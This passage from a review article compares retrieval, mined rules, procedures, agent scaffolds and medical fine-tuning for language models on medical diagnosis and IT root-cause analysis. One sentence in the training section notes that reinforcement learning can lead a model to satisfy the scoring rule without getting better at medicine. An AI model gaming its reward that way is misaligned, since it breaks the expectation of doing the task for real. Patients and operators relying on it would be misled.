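| MMLU-Med (exams) | 89.4% | 87.2% | 72.9% | 75.5% |
| MedQA (exams) | 84.0% | 82.8% | 65.0% | 66.6% |
| MedMCQA (exams) | 69.9% | 66.7% | 55.3% | 58.0% |
| PubMedQA (research) | 39.6% | 70.6% | 36.0% | 67.4% |
| BioASQ (research) | 84.3% | 92.6% | 74.3% | 90.3% |

Most of the gain came from the two sets of research questions, whose answers are in particular abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Xiong and colleagues removed those abstracts from the questions, but the search could retrieve them. For PubMedQA, the right abstract was the first result 79.6% of the time. Exam questions are closer to diagnosis because they usually require combining several findings. On those, GPT-3.5 gained one to three points and GPT-4 lost one to three.

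Accuracy also depended on which collection the model searched. When GPT-3.5 could search only textbooks, its accuracy on PubMedQA fell from 36.0% to between 25.6% and 31.0%, depending on the search method. The position of a correct passage within the retrieved text also affected accuracy, which was lowest when the passage was in the middle.

### Where the evidence gets lost

An accuracy score doesn't show which step failed. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check each step for 100 patient questions and 100 exam-style questions. Each question had a list of facts that an adequate answer must include. The system retrieved 16 passages per question from a large collection of abstracts, textbooks, guidelines and encyclopedia articles.

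The search was the first weak point. Only 21.8% of the passages supported at least one of the necessary facts, and for 31% of the questions none did. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the necessary facts, and 27.8% for exam-style questions. One reason is that similarity mostly reflects topic, but the evidence that separates two diagnoses may not resemble the question. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer.

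The models also made poor use of what the search found. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama-3.1-8B cited 27.4%. More than half of the retrieved passages each model cited were irrelevant. In one answer, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen because a cited study had used that dose, although the study didn't examine whether the dose was safe.

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The share of GPT-4o's answers without a factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%. Both GPT-4o and Llama covered a necessary fact more fully when the search found it and they cited the passage. When the search missed the fact, they covered it less fully than without retrieval. Llama's completeness score for these facts fell from 46.7% to 39.4%. The retrieved passages seem to have led the models to leave out information they would otherwise have included.

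Kim and colleagues then tried to improve the search. Their model first answers without retrieved passages, and the reasoning in that answer becomes the search query. A small model trained on the experts' judgements then removes passages that look irrelevant. For Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary retrieval added 2.1 points on five sets of medical questions. The filter alone added 3.9 points, the new query alone 4.8, and the two together 6.6.

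The new query misdirects the search when the model's first guess is wrong. In one child's case, the model initially suspected parvovirus, so the search returned evidence about parvovirus and nothing about the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, an infection spread by ticks.

### Stronger models gain less

Kim and colleagues tested nine models, each with no retrieval, ordinary retrieval and improved retrieval. This is one of the few studies that vary both the model and the engineering. The table shows average accuracy on the five question sets, with changes in percentage points.

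| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 |

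Without retrieval, replacing Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-5.4 adds 28.6 points. Improved retrieval raises Llama's score by 6.6 points but lowers GPT-5.4's by 1.0, an interaction of −7.6 points. A better model and better retrieval are therefore substitutes on these questions, and the model matters much more. A ceiling effect can't fully explain this, because it would shrink a gain but not turn it into a loss. GPT-5.4's loss with ordinary retrieval is statistically clear, but its loss with improved retrieval could be due to chance.

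The pattern was similar on 1,278 published clinical cases, where models had to give the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 85.4% to 80.4%, and improved retrieval brought it back to 84.4%. Llama-3.1-8B gained 5.0 points from improved retrieval. Retrieval probably helps strong models less because they have already learned most of what is in textbooks and abstracts, so relevant passages add little, while irrelevant ones can still cause errors. Kim and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it directly.

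The most encouraging results come from 2,019 real dermatology consultations, for which the models had to list possible diagnoses without being given options. With improved retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B's first diagnosis matched one in the patient's record in 54.7% of cases, up from 44.2%. The 70B version's match rate rose from 58.7% to 64.0%. The researchers could test only models that the hospital could host itself, which excluded GPT-5.4, so it's unclear whether retrieval would help the strongest models with real consultations.

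Findings differ in other studies on which models benefit. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten question sets, using four search methods and four collections. Retrieval usually changed scores by no more than one or two points, less than the choice of model did. Passages from Yahoo Answers, a public forum, helped about as much as passages from medical textbooks. The researchers conclude that the main problem is the models' limited ability to use evidence. The similar scores could also mean that the search rarely found useful evidence in any of the collections, a problem Kim and colleagues observed.

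The exam scores in that study also warrant some caution. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.8% on MedQA without retrieval, while Kim and colleagues report 67.2% on a sample of 500 MedQA questions, a gap too large for sampling alone to explain.

*MRAG* (2026), a benchmark in English and Chinese, found that retrieval helped on all its tasks and that larger models benefited more. Differences in the tasks and collections may partly explain the conflicting results. In Kim and colleagues' tests of the improved system, using the full collection raised accuracy on the published cases, but using only Wikipedia or only medical references lowered it.

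Very small models may also be too weak to benefit from retrieved text. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found no significant gain from textbook passages for two models with 4 billion weights, one general and one medical. The study suggests that models of this size struggle to read several new passages while answering the question.

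### Facts that the model doesn't have

Retrieval helps much more when the answer is in a specific document that the model doesn't know well. In *RAG-X*, Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) asked 59 questions about 11 American guidelines on preventive care. Retrieval raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 35% to 71% and that of Gemma 2 9B from 33% to 69%, but Qwen2.5-7B only went from 50% to 54%. All three did better with a few retrieved passages than with the whole document in the prompt, so searching for relevant passages helped.

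These questions test whether a model can find a stated fact, which is only a small part of diagnosis. The models are also small, and a frontier model may already know public guidelines. Even on these questions, a right answer doesn't prove that retrieval worked. Sivakumar and colleagues classified 33.9% of responses across their experiments as "lucky guesses", in which the model answered correctly although the search had missed the answer.

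The case for retrieval in medicine is strongest for information that no public model could have learned, such as a hospital's own protocols, a guideline published last month or the patient's earlier records. Common benchmarks contain little of this information, so the weak results for GPT-5.4 are evidence against retrieving textbook knowledge, but not against including a hospital's own documents in the prompt.

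### Past incidents in IT operations

Much of the knowledge in IT operations is private, so retrieval should help more there. Many companies also keep reports of past failures, including the causes that engineers found. According to *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), the first researchers to use language models on such reports fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on incidents at Microsoft.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues put similar past incidents in GPT-4's prompt instead and compared the results with those of fine-tuned GPT-3. Both the model and the method differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the retrieved incidents. RCACopilot, another Microsoft system from that year, first collected diagnostic data by following steps that engineers had defined for each type of alert. A language model then used similar past incidents to help predict the category of the cause.

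The reports in these studies were private, so Tran and colleagues collected 950 public ones from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause and asked models to state it in their own words. To test retrieval, they used 30% of the reports as test cases and, for each one, gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 the five most similar past incidents from the other 70%.

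The gains were small. For GPT-4.1, the score for how closely its answers matched the engineers' accounts in meaning rose from 81.7 to 82.4 on Azure, from 81.0 to 81.1 on Google Cloud and from 79.8 to 80.9 on GitHub. METEOR, which is based mainly on shared words, rose on Azure but fell by about two points on both Google Cloud and GitHub. The paper doesn't specify whether the scores without retrieval come from the same 30% of reports, so even these small differences are uncertain.

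The scores are also a poor measure of diagnosis. In one incident, customers couldn't attach files to support requests because engineers had changed the configuration of a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. A model blamed "the backend service, API, or database" and still scored well, because its answer repeated the symptom in similar words. The researchers checked 125 of GPT-4.1's answers by hand and judged 34 correct, but only four of those were precise. They report no such check for answers produced with retrieved incidents, so retrieval might have improved the diagnoses more than the scores indicate, or not at all.

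### Labelled examples of normal and abnormal logs

*TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) reports much larger gains on a simpler task. The study used logs from two supercomputing systems (BGL and Thunderbird), a distributed file system (HDFS) and a cloud platform (OpenStack). Each run had 600 "incidents" of five consecutive log lines, 150 from each dataset, and half of the incidents were anomalous. With retrieval, the model also saw the three most similar other incidents, each with its correct label.

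The main measure was F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies that the model catches. Claude Haiku 4.5's overall F1 rose from 0.566 to 0.695. The published rates imply that its accuracy rose from about 56% to 73%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy shows the improvement more clearly than F1 here, because a program that called every incident anomalous would get an F1 of 0.667.

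| Dataset | Haiku's F1 without retrieval | Haiku's F1 with retrieval | Share called anomalous without retrieval | Share called anomalous with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 0.704 | 0.938 | 92% | 57% |
| Thunderbird | 0.735 | 0.920 | 86% | 59% |
| HDFS | 0.261 | 0.342 | 11% | 24% |
| OpenStack | 0.216 | 0.337 | 18% | 17% |

The figures for BGL and Thunderbird imply that Haiku caught every anomaly with or without retrieval, and that retrieval helped by reducing false alarms. These fell from 63 to 10 of the 75 normal incidents in BGL and from 54 to 13 of the 75 in Thunderbird. The labelled examples seem to have taught the model what normal logs look like, much as fault-free profiles do for metrics.

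Llama-3.1-70B also improved on all four datasets, with the largest gain on OpenStack, from 0.222 to 0.618. The researchers ran Haiku and this Llama model only once each. Two smaller models, run three times, showed similarly large gains on BGL and Thunderbird. Every model still did poorly on HDFS, probably because its labels apply to blocks of data whose log lines are often scattered, so five consecutive lines may leave out the evidence.

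These results don't measure root cause analysis, because Patel and colleagues didn't score the sentence the models wrote about each incident's cause. Leaked labels may also explain part of the gains. The system never retrieved the incident it was labeling, but logs are repetitive, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have retrieved near-duplicates. Patel and colleagues don't report a control that takes the majority label of the three retrieved incidents without using a language model, so it's unclear how much the model adds to the search.

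### Copying the name of the failed component

Lee and colleagues come closest to distinguishing whether a past case helps as a precedent or by giving away the answer. They gave Qwen3-4B incidents from the bank in OpenRCA, using the older prompt without fault-free profiles. They added a worked example in which DeepSeek-R1 reasoned step by step to the correct cause of a different incident. The example had the same faulty component as the target incident in some tests and a different one in others. In a third group of tests, they masked the component names.

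| Worked example | Correct component named first | Answer matches the example's component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | – |
| Same component, names visible | 56% | 56% |
| Same component, names masked | 21% | – |
| Different component, names visible | 9% | 44% |

A matching example added 40 points, but only 5 when the names were masked. When the example had a different cause, the model still copied the example's component in 44% of answers, and accuracy was lower than with no example. Most of the benefit therefore came from the name rather than from the demonstration of how to diagnose a failure.

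This result may not fully carry over to retrieval. Lee and colleagues chose the examples themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often a search would find a matching one. Masking may also have made the reasoning harder to follow, in which case the experiment understates its value. The test used only one small model, and a stronger one might copy less and learn more from the reasoning. Still, any test that retrieves solved cases with their answers could have the same copying problem, and an overall score wouldn't reveal it.

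An engineer could fairly reply that copying is often right, because failures recur. If the same server has run out of memory four times this year, a system that recognises the fifth time is useful whether or not it reasons well. Judging by Lee and colleagues' figures, the search probably wouldn't need to be very accurate. Suppose the search finds an example with the right component in a share p of incidents, and the model behaves as it did in the experiment. Accuracy is then 56% × p + 9% × (1 − p), which exceeds the original 16% once p is above about 15%.

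By the same arithmetic, a program that just returned the component from the retrieved case would be right in a share p of incidents, and would beat Qwen3-4B once p was above about 17%. If the search is good enough to be useful, adding a small model with a poor prompt may only make the results worse. A retrieval system for recurring failures should therefore have to beat both a plain lookup and the same model without retrieval.

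New failures are harder because the most similar past case has the wrong answer. Patel and colleagues warn that when an incident has no precedent, the model has to rely on its own judgement, which is much less reliable without retrieval. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a misleading precedent can be worse than none. A fairer test would search only incidents that preceded the one being diagnosed and report results for recurring and new causes separately. Neither TriCalRAG nor CloudIR-Bench does this, so their averages don't show how much retrieval would help an operator with a failure that the company has never seen.

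## Written rules, prescribed procedures and agent scaffolds

Engineers can summarise many past incidents as written rules and put the rules in every prompt, instead of searching for a similar past incident each time. Some rules state facts about faults or diseases, for example that a sudden jump in disk reads points to a read overload even when the processor is also busy. Others prescribe how to reason, such as listing all the anomalies and preferring the earliest. An agent scaffold can enforce such a procedure by using a program to select the next step.

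A better general model may be able to work out a good procedure for itself, but it can't work out how one company's servers normally behave. The experiments mostly fit this expectation. Facts about the monitored system have helped both weak and strong models, while prescribed procedures and ready-made tools have helped strong models less and sometimes worsened their performance.

### Keeping the evidence the same

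Most diagnostic agents collect evidence while they reason, so changing their instructions also changes the evidence they collect. Gopal and Krishnan avoided this problem by having a program extract the abnormal metric readings for each half-hour window in advance. Every version of their system ran on GPT-5.2 and received the same readings, tools for looking up logs and traces, and lists of possible components and reasons. Only the rules and the procedure differed. All versions also received a description of the monitored system, including which data to consult for which faults, so even the version without rules had some domain knowledge.

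The procedure has five steps:

1. List every anomaly.
2. Group the anomalies by component and time, starting a new group after a gap of more than three minutes.
3. Identify the type of fault and the starting time for each group.
4. Choose the cause, keeping the group that started first. Dismiss a later group only if it shows no independent sign of a fault.
5. Check the choice for consistency.

In the version without the procedure, the prompt told the model to read all the evidence before drawing a conclusion and to use its own judgement. The model still had to list its candidates and justify ruling any out.

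### Mining rules from diagnosed failures

The online market in OpenRCA runs as two separate deployments with the same layout and the same 15 types of fault. Gopal and Krishnan derived rules from the 70 failures in deployment 1 and tested them on the 78 failures in deployment 2. GPT-5.2 did the mining:

1. It diagnosed each failure in deployment 1 without any rules.
2. It then received the correct answer, traced the evidence leading to it, and looked for the point where the original diagnosis had gone wrong.
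3. It wrote general rules that would have led to the right answer. Each rule had to cite a specific reading, log message or trace. This produced 429 rules.
4. It grouped the rules by type of fault and merged them into 158.

In one failure, the shipping service was overloaded with disk reads. Without rules, GPT-5.2 identified the large reads but ruled out the shipping service because the checkout service had become abnormal earlier. When given a rule that sustained reads above 100 MB per measurement indicate a read overload, it compared the shipping service's 2,410 MB with the checkout service's 4 to 31 MB and correctly chose the shipping service.

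That rule came from a manual set, which the researchers wrote with an AI coding assistant after inspecting 25 of the 57 incident windows in deployment 1. As a control, they had GPT-5.2 write a set of rules from only the names of the faults and metrics. The control tests whether a longer prompt with a detailed list of possible faults would help as much as rules based on real failures.

### What the rules and the procedure contributed

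The following table gives exact-match accuracy on deployment 2, with the number of failures solved out of 78.

| | With the procedure | Without the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 14.10% (11) | 28.21% (22) |
| Control rules | 19.23% (15) | not tested |
| Manual rules | 24.36% (19) | not tested |
| Mined rules | 35.90% (28) | 42.31% (33) |

With the procedure in place, adding the mined rules led to 17 more solved failures, while adding the control rules led to four more. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the information about real failures in the mined rules. The control set may have been unusually poor, though, because 53 of its 180 references were to metrics that never appeared in the evidence, compared with one of 168 in the mined set. The mined rules also did better than the manual ones, but they drew on every failure in deployment 1, so their advantage may come from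 more data rather than a better method.

Removing the procedure doubled the number of failures solved without rules, from 11 to 22. In deployment 1, it raised the number from 12 to 19 out of 70.

Some of these differences could be due to chance, especially as Gopal and Krishnan made many comparisons and ran almost every version only once. They applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value in a family of comparisons by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. After correction, the gain from the mined rules is still significant (p = 0.008), but their advantages over the control (p = 0.06) and the manual rules (p = 0.24) are not. No difference between versions with and without the procedure is significant after correction either. The largest, from 11 to 22, had a p-value of 0.025 before correction and 0.074 after it. The evidence that the rules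 helped is fairly strong, while the evidence that the procedure did harm is only suggestive.

### Why the earliest anomaly misled the model

To find out which part of the procedure lowered accuracy, the researchers deleted only the instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly. Accuracy on deployment 2 rose from 14.10% to 24.36%, or eight more failures diagnosed correctly, compared with 11 more after removing the whole procedure. The median error in the starting time fell from 700 seconds to 34.

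The earliest anomaly can point to the cause, since a cause comes before its effects, but it can also be left over from a previous fault. Faults in OpenRCA's online market followed one another closely, with a median gap of 26.6 minutes in deployment 1, so a half-hour window can begin with leftover anomalies. When the model was told to prefer the earliest anomaly, 53% of the starting times it gave were at the edge of the window, where no fault had started, compared with 15% without the instruction. Leftover anomalies may explain the difference, though the researchers didn't test this directly. If this explanation is right, the instruction might do less harm in a system where failures are rare.

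Adding the mined rules and removing the procedure are partial substitutes. Making both changes led to 22 more solved failures, six fewer than the sum of their separate gains. One reason is that some of the mined rules are about procedure as well as faults. By the researchers' count, 37 of the 158 rules cover how to choose a starting time or decide between candidates, and seven of those contradict the procedure's instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly. Part of the rules' benefit therefore came from counteracting a bad procedure, but adding them after the procedure was removed still led to 11 more solved failures.

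### How far the rules carry over

Deployment 2 had different failures and different copies of the components, but the same layout and types of fault as deployment 1. The result shows that rules can transfer between two installations of one system, but it doesn't show that they would work at another company. The rules rarely mention particular components, so the model wasn't simply copying names, which is what Qwen3-4B did in Lee and colleagues' test with worked examples.

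Rules based on only one or two failures didn't transfer. For the three rarest types of fault, the model named the right reason 12.5% of the time with or without the mined rules. For the other twelve types, its accuracy rose from 25.0% to 57.1% with the rules.

The manual rules also helped at the telecom company and the bank, but the researchers had written them partly from the failures used in the test. When they rescored the telecom results on 31 failures that they had probably not used to write the rules, the rules raised accuracy from 22.6% to 51.6%. This gain remains statistically significant after correction, but it would not if one result had been different.

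A small comparison suggests that written rules help weaker models more. On deployment 1, the manual rules raised GPT-5.2's score from 17.14% to 25.71% and the open model Gemma 4 31B's from 10.00% to 25.71%. Gemma's gain was about 7 points larger, but that difference amounts to five failures, and the manual rules came partly from the same deployment.

### The same rules in different scaffolds

RCAFlow, the system that lost about two-thirds of its accuracy without its knowledge base, combines facts, procedures and an agent scaffold. In *RCAFlow*, Gao, Cai and Yang (2026) had a language model write the system's workflows, which can run steps in sequence or in parallel, or try alternatives until one works. Each workflow also records the conditions for each step and the tools it needs. During diagnosis, one agent plans from the matching workflow, and others divide up the task, run the analysis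 and check whether the evidence is sufficient.

The workflows came from a rule file distributed with the original OpenRCA agent, and Gao and colleagues also gave rules from that file to the other systems they compared. With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, the original agent solved only 7.35% of failures at the bank. *Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that follows standard operating procedures, and Gao and colleagues' reproduction of it solved 27.21%. RCAFlow solved 40.44%. The same rules evidently help much more in some scaffolds than in others.

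This appears to conflict with the finding that a procedure made GPT-5.2 worse, possibly because the two procedures serve different purposes. One of RCAFlow's rules is to calculate thresholds from the full series of readings before selecting a time window, which prevents a mistake in data analysis. An agent that writes its own analysis code needs that advice. Gopal and Krishnan had already done the analysis, so their procedure mainly affected how the model weighed the results.

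Better models have also raised scores in an unchanged scaffold. In the original OpenRCA agent, DeepSeek-V3 solved 7.35% of failures at the bank, 5.41% at the online market and 5.88% at the telecom company. GPT-5.2 solved 27.94%, 14.19% and 29.41% in the same agent, although a different team ran that test. GPT-5.2 therefore solved 2.6 to 5 times as many failures, but still fewer than RCAFlow solved with DeepSeek-V3.

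### Four models in six frameworks

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, tested four models in six frameworks, one of the fullest sets of model and framework combinations in this field. Two of the frameworks are specialised agents built from scratch: RCA-Agent (the original OpenRCA agent) and mABC, in which several agents with different roles collaborate. The other four use Codex or Claude Code, general agents that can write and run code. They tested the general agent alone, with three similar past diagnoses in its prompt, and with their own harness, OpsHarness, before and after it had learned from past failures.

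OpsHarness begins with general instructions on diagnosis and an automatically generated profile of the system. After each diagnosis, an engineer reports the actual cause. The harness compares successful and failed attempts and proposes new rules, workflows or analysis tools. It adopts only changes that improve accuracy or cost on the cases that prompted them and don't worsen results on a separate set.

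The six datasets were the three OpenRCA systems and three demonstration systems from RCAEval, a collection of deliberately injected faults. The researchers used the first 80% of failures in each dataset for learning and the last 20% for testing. The table shows exact-match accuracy averaged over all six.

| | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
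| mABC | 9.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| RCA-Agent | 16.8% | 24.0% | 16.0% | 14.9% | 17.9% |
| General agent alone | 51.2% | 46.2% | 26.8% | 20.3% | 36.1% |
| General agent with past diagnoses | 45.3% | 43.4% | 34.1% | 30.8% | 38.4% |
| OpsHarness before learning | 52.8% | 51.2% | 37.8% | 31.6% | 43.4% |
| OpsHarness after learning | 66.0% | 65.8% | 55.7% | 48.4% | 59.0% |

Huang and colleagues give the average for OpsHarness before learning as 41.4%, but the four results in their own table average 43.4%.

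The frameworks' average scores range over 53 points, from 5.6% to 59.0%, while the models' range over 16 points, from 24.8% to 40.3%. Much of the difference between frameworks comes from the two specialised agents, which did worse than a general agent with no knowledge of the system. Without them, the ranges are 23 points for frameworks and 21 for models, and the framework accounts for 48% of the variance in scores and the model for 47%. In the coding leaderboards that *Model or Scaffold?* examined, the model mattered far more than the scaffold.

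The results also show which kinds of engineering remain useful as models improve:

- Past diagnoses in the prompt added 10.5 points for DeepSeek-V4 but lowered GPT-5.5's score by 5.9, much as retrieval helped weak models and hurt GPT-5.4 on medical questions.
- The general instructions and system profile added 11.3 points for DeepSeek-V4 and only 1.6 for GPT-5.5.
- Learning from past failures added between 13 and 18 points for every model.

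The last result is the best evidence in these experiments that a strong model still benefits from knowledge of a particular system. But model and harness are partly substitutes. The full harness added 28.1 points for DeepSeek-V4 and 14.8 for GPT-5.5, about 13 points less. With the full harness, DeepSeek-V4 scored 48.4%, slightly below GPT-5.5 in Codex alone.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The test set for the telecom company has only 11 failures, so one failure changes the score by nine percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code and the other models in Codex, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that model from the effect of its agent. Scores for specialised agents also vary greatly between studies. mABC with GPT-4o solved about 26% of the bank's failures in Gao and colleagues' reproduction, but 10.7% with the much newer GPT-5.5 in Huang and colleagues' test.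 Differences in the incidents and the rules supplied may explain part of the gap, but a low score for a competitor's system is weak evidence against it.

OpsHarness raised average accuracy from 24% to 74% on private data from a large cloud provider. This gain is much larger than on the public datasets, as one would expect if general models know less about a private system. But the private data contain only 88 confirmed anomalies, all of which occurred during software changes.

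### Ready-made tools or the model's own code

A scaffold can also take over part of the analysis. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen models on 375 injected faults from RCAEval. In one set-up, the model had to write its own Python code to analyse the metrics. In another, it could instead use 24 ready-made tools for retrieving readings, detecting anomalies and ranking the likely causes. The table shows how often each model named the right component first.

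| Model | Own code | Ready-made tools | Effect of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8% | 45.7% | +30.9 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.6% | 54.0% | +14.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.6% | 69.2% | +33.6 points |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.4% | 78.0% | −7.4 points |

The tools helped the three weaker models a great deal but made the strongest, Qwen3.7-Plus, less accurate. Luo and colleagues' records show that this happened because the model sometimes abandoned a correct suggestion after looking at other anomalies. The tools' first ranking put the right component on top in more than 80% of its diagnoses. In one case, the ranking correctly identified the login service, which was responding slowly, but the model blamed the payment service after another tool highlighted unusual memory use there. Qwen3.7-Plus did better with only the tools that rank causes, reaching 82.8% in less than half the time it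 needed with its own code.

The tools still raised Qwen3.7-Plus's accuracy in identifying the type of fault from 41.4% to 49.0%. It almost never recognised lost packets in either set-up. Luo and colleagues conclude that strong models need tools that distinguish between competing explanations, rather than more tools that rank anomalies by size. The study used only metrics and a single family of models, so the point at which ready-made tools stop helping may differ for other data or models.

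Using more agents can also help, but it costs more. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing faults in self-driving heavy vehicles in which several agents work separately, each using a different established method of root cause analysis. The system included the faulty file among its top three suggestions in 10 of 12 past incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent, but with so few incidents the difference could easily be chance. The median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent.

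### Medprompt and the arrival of reasoning models

The best-known prompting method in medicine is Medprompt, which Microsoft researchers developed for GPT-4 in 2023. It searches for solved exam questions similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt, with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote. These example questions are the only part of the method specific to medicine. The model then works through the new question step by step several times, with the answer options in different orders, and Medprompt takes the most frequent answer.

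*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that Medprompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on MedQA from 78.9% with a plain prompt to 90.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, scored 96.0% with a plain prompt. Switching to o1-preview therefore raised accuracy more than Medprompt did, without any medical engineering by the user.

Contamination doesn't easily explain this result. On 275 questions from a Japanese licensing exam held after o1-preview's training data ended, the model scored 98.2%, while GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 92.7%.

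Parts of Medprompt had become less useful or even harmful. Adding five example questions lowered o1-preview's score on MedQA, and a more detailed task description helped only slightly. Taking the most frequent of several answers still raised accuracy on every test, but that technique works in any field. A ceiling effect explains part of the lost value, but not why the examples lowered the score. A likelier reason is that o1-preview already did the step-by-step reasoning the examples were meant to encourage.

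### A simulated panel of doctors

Exam questions supply all the findings, so they can't show whether a procedure helps a model decide what to ask. To test this, some of the same Microsoft researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a benchmark called SDBench (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*). Each case begins with a description of two or three sentences. One describes a 29-year-old woman admitted to hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around her tonsils. The model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

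A second model has the case file and reveals a finding only on request. If the file doesn't contain a requested result, the model makes up a plausible one. A third model judges whether the diagnosis is close enough to lead to essentially the same treatment, and its verdicts mostly matched physicians' verdicts. The researchers also estimated the cost of each visit and test.

The diagnostic system MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses up to three tests that best distinguish them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for errors. These roles prescribe a way of reasoning and contain almost no facts about diseases.

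| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Replacing GPT-4o with o3 added 29.3 points, while the most accurate version of MAI-DxO added 6.9 to o3. MAI-DxO added an average of 11 points across models from several companies. The smaller gain for o3 fits the pattern of stronger models benefiting less, but o3 also had less room to improve. MAI-DxO eliminated about a third of o3's errors, so this prescribed procedure helped a strong reasoning model, unlike the procedure Gopal and Krishnan tested. All of these models are now well behind the best available, and the value of MAI-DxO may have changed since.

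For o3, the clearer benefit was lower cost. The cheaper version of MAI-DxO matched o3's accuracy while spending about 70% less. Some of that saving may be possible without a panel of simulated doctors. The plain prompt told models to order enough tests to reach a diagnosis and didn't mention cost, whereas MAI-DxO assigned one of its simulated doctors to limit spending. The comparison would be fairer if the plain prompt also mentioned that tests cost money.

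## Training on medical text and cases

Most of the systems described so far don't change the model's weights. Makers of specialised medical models do, so that the model stores medical knowledge instead of getting it from a prompt. Many early reports of large gains came from unfair comparisons. More recent methods, which train on exam questions and patient cases, improve small models, but newer general models of the same size have scored even higher.

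### What each kind of training changes

Continued pretraining on medical text seems to teach the language of medicine sooner than the facts. *MedLLM* (2026) gives an extreme example, using a model with only 0.1 billion weights. Training on 1.26 billion tokens of medical text roughly halved the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, but its average accuracy on three sets of medical questions went from 29.9% to 30.0%.

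Larger models do learn some facts this way, but slowly. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight general Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights on German medical web pages. They saved each model at 18 points during training and merged each saved version with the original model to preserve its ability to follow instructions. GPT-5-mini then compared the trained and original models' free-text answers. Its preference for the trained models reached 90% of the eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Ratings for clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, but those for factuality kept rising.

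Scores from AI judges are not very reliable. Ren and colleagues had two judges score the same answers to health questions, and the average was 0.247 with GPT-4.1 and 0.420 with GPT-4.1-mini. However, Doll and colleagues also measured the change in the models' word choice without a judge, and it too settled early, after 1.9 billion tokens. The evidence that preference settles sooner than accuracy comes from six models and narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.06). If the difference is real, brief training may make a model sound more like a doctor without teaching it much more medicine.

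Supervised fine-tuning depends on worked answers, which a stronger model often writes because doctors' time is expensive. Ma and colleagues warn that the trained model may copy the style of the reasoning without its logic and may also inherit the stronger model's biases.

Reinforcement learning can train a model without worked answers, as long as there is a way to score the answers the model produces. But the model may learn to satisfy the scoring rule without getting better at medicine.

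### Why early medical models seemed to win

In 2024, Jeong and colleagues compared seven medical language models with their base models. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ten medical models and added a round of fine-tuning and questions about clinical notes. It also reviewed how the developers of these ten models had tested them. Of the seven publications reviewed, four compared the medical model with its base model, two partly allowed for the effect of the prompt, and none checked whether the differences could be due to chance.

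Some of the comparisons were set up in ways that clearly favoured the new model. MediTron-70B was fine-tuned on Indian medical entrance exam questions from MedMCQA and then compared on that test with Clinical-Camel-70B, which was only prompted. MediTron's advantage could have come entirely from this fine-tuning rather than from its earlier training on medical articles.

The base models may also have seen much of that material. Almost all of the ten medical models were trained mainly on PubMed papers, which public datasets for training general models often include.

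### Ten medical models against their base models

The models in this test are now history. They had 7 to 70 billion weights and came from Llama 2, Llama 3 and an early Mistral model. The method is still a good one:

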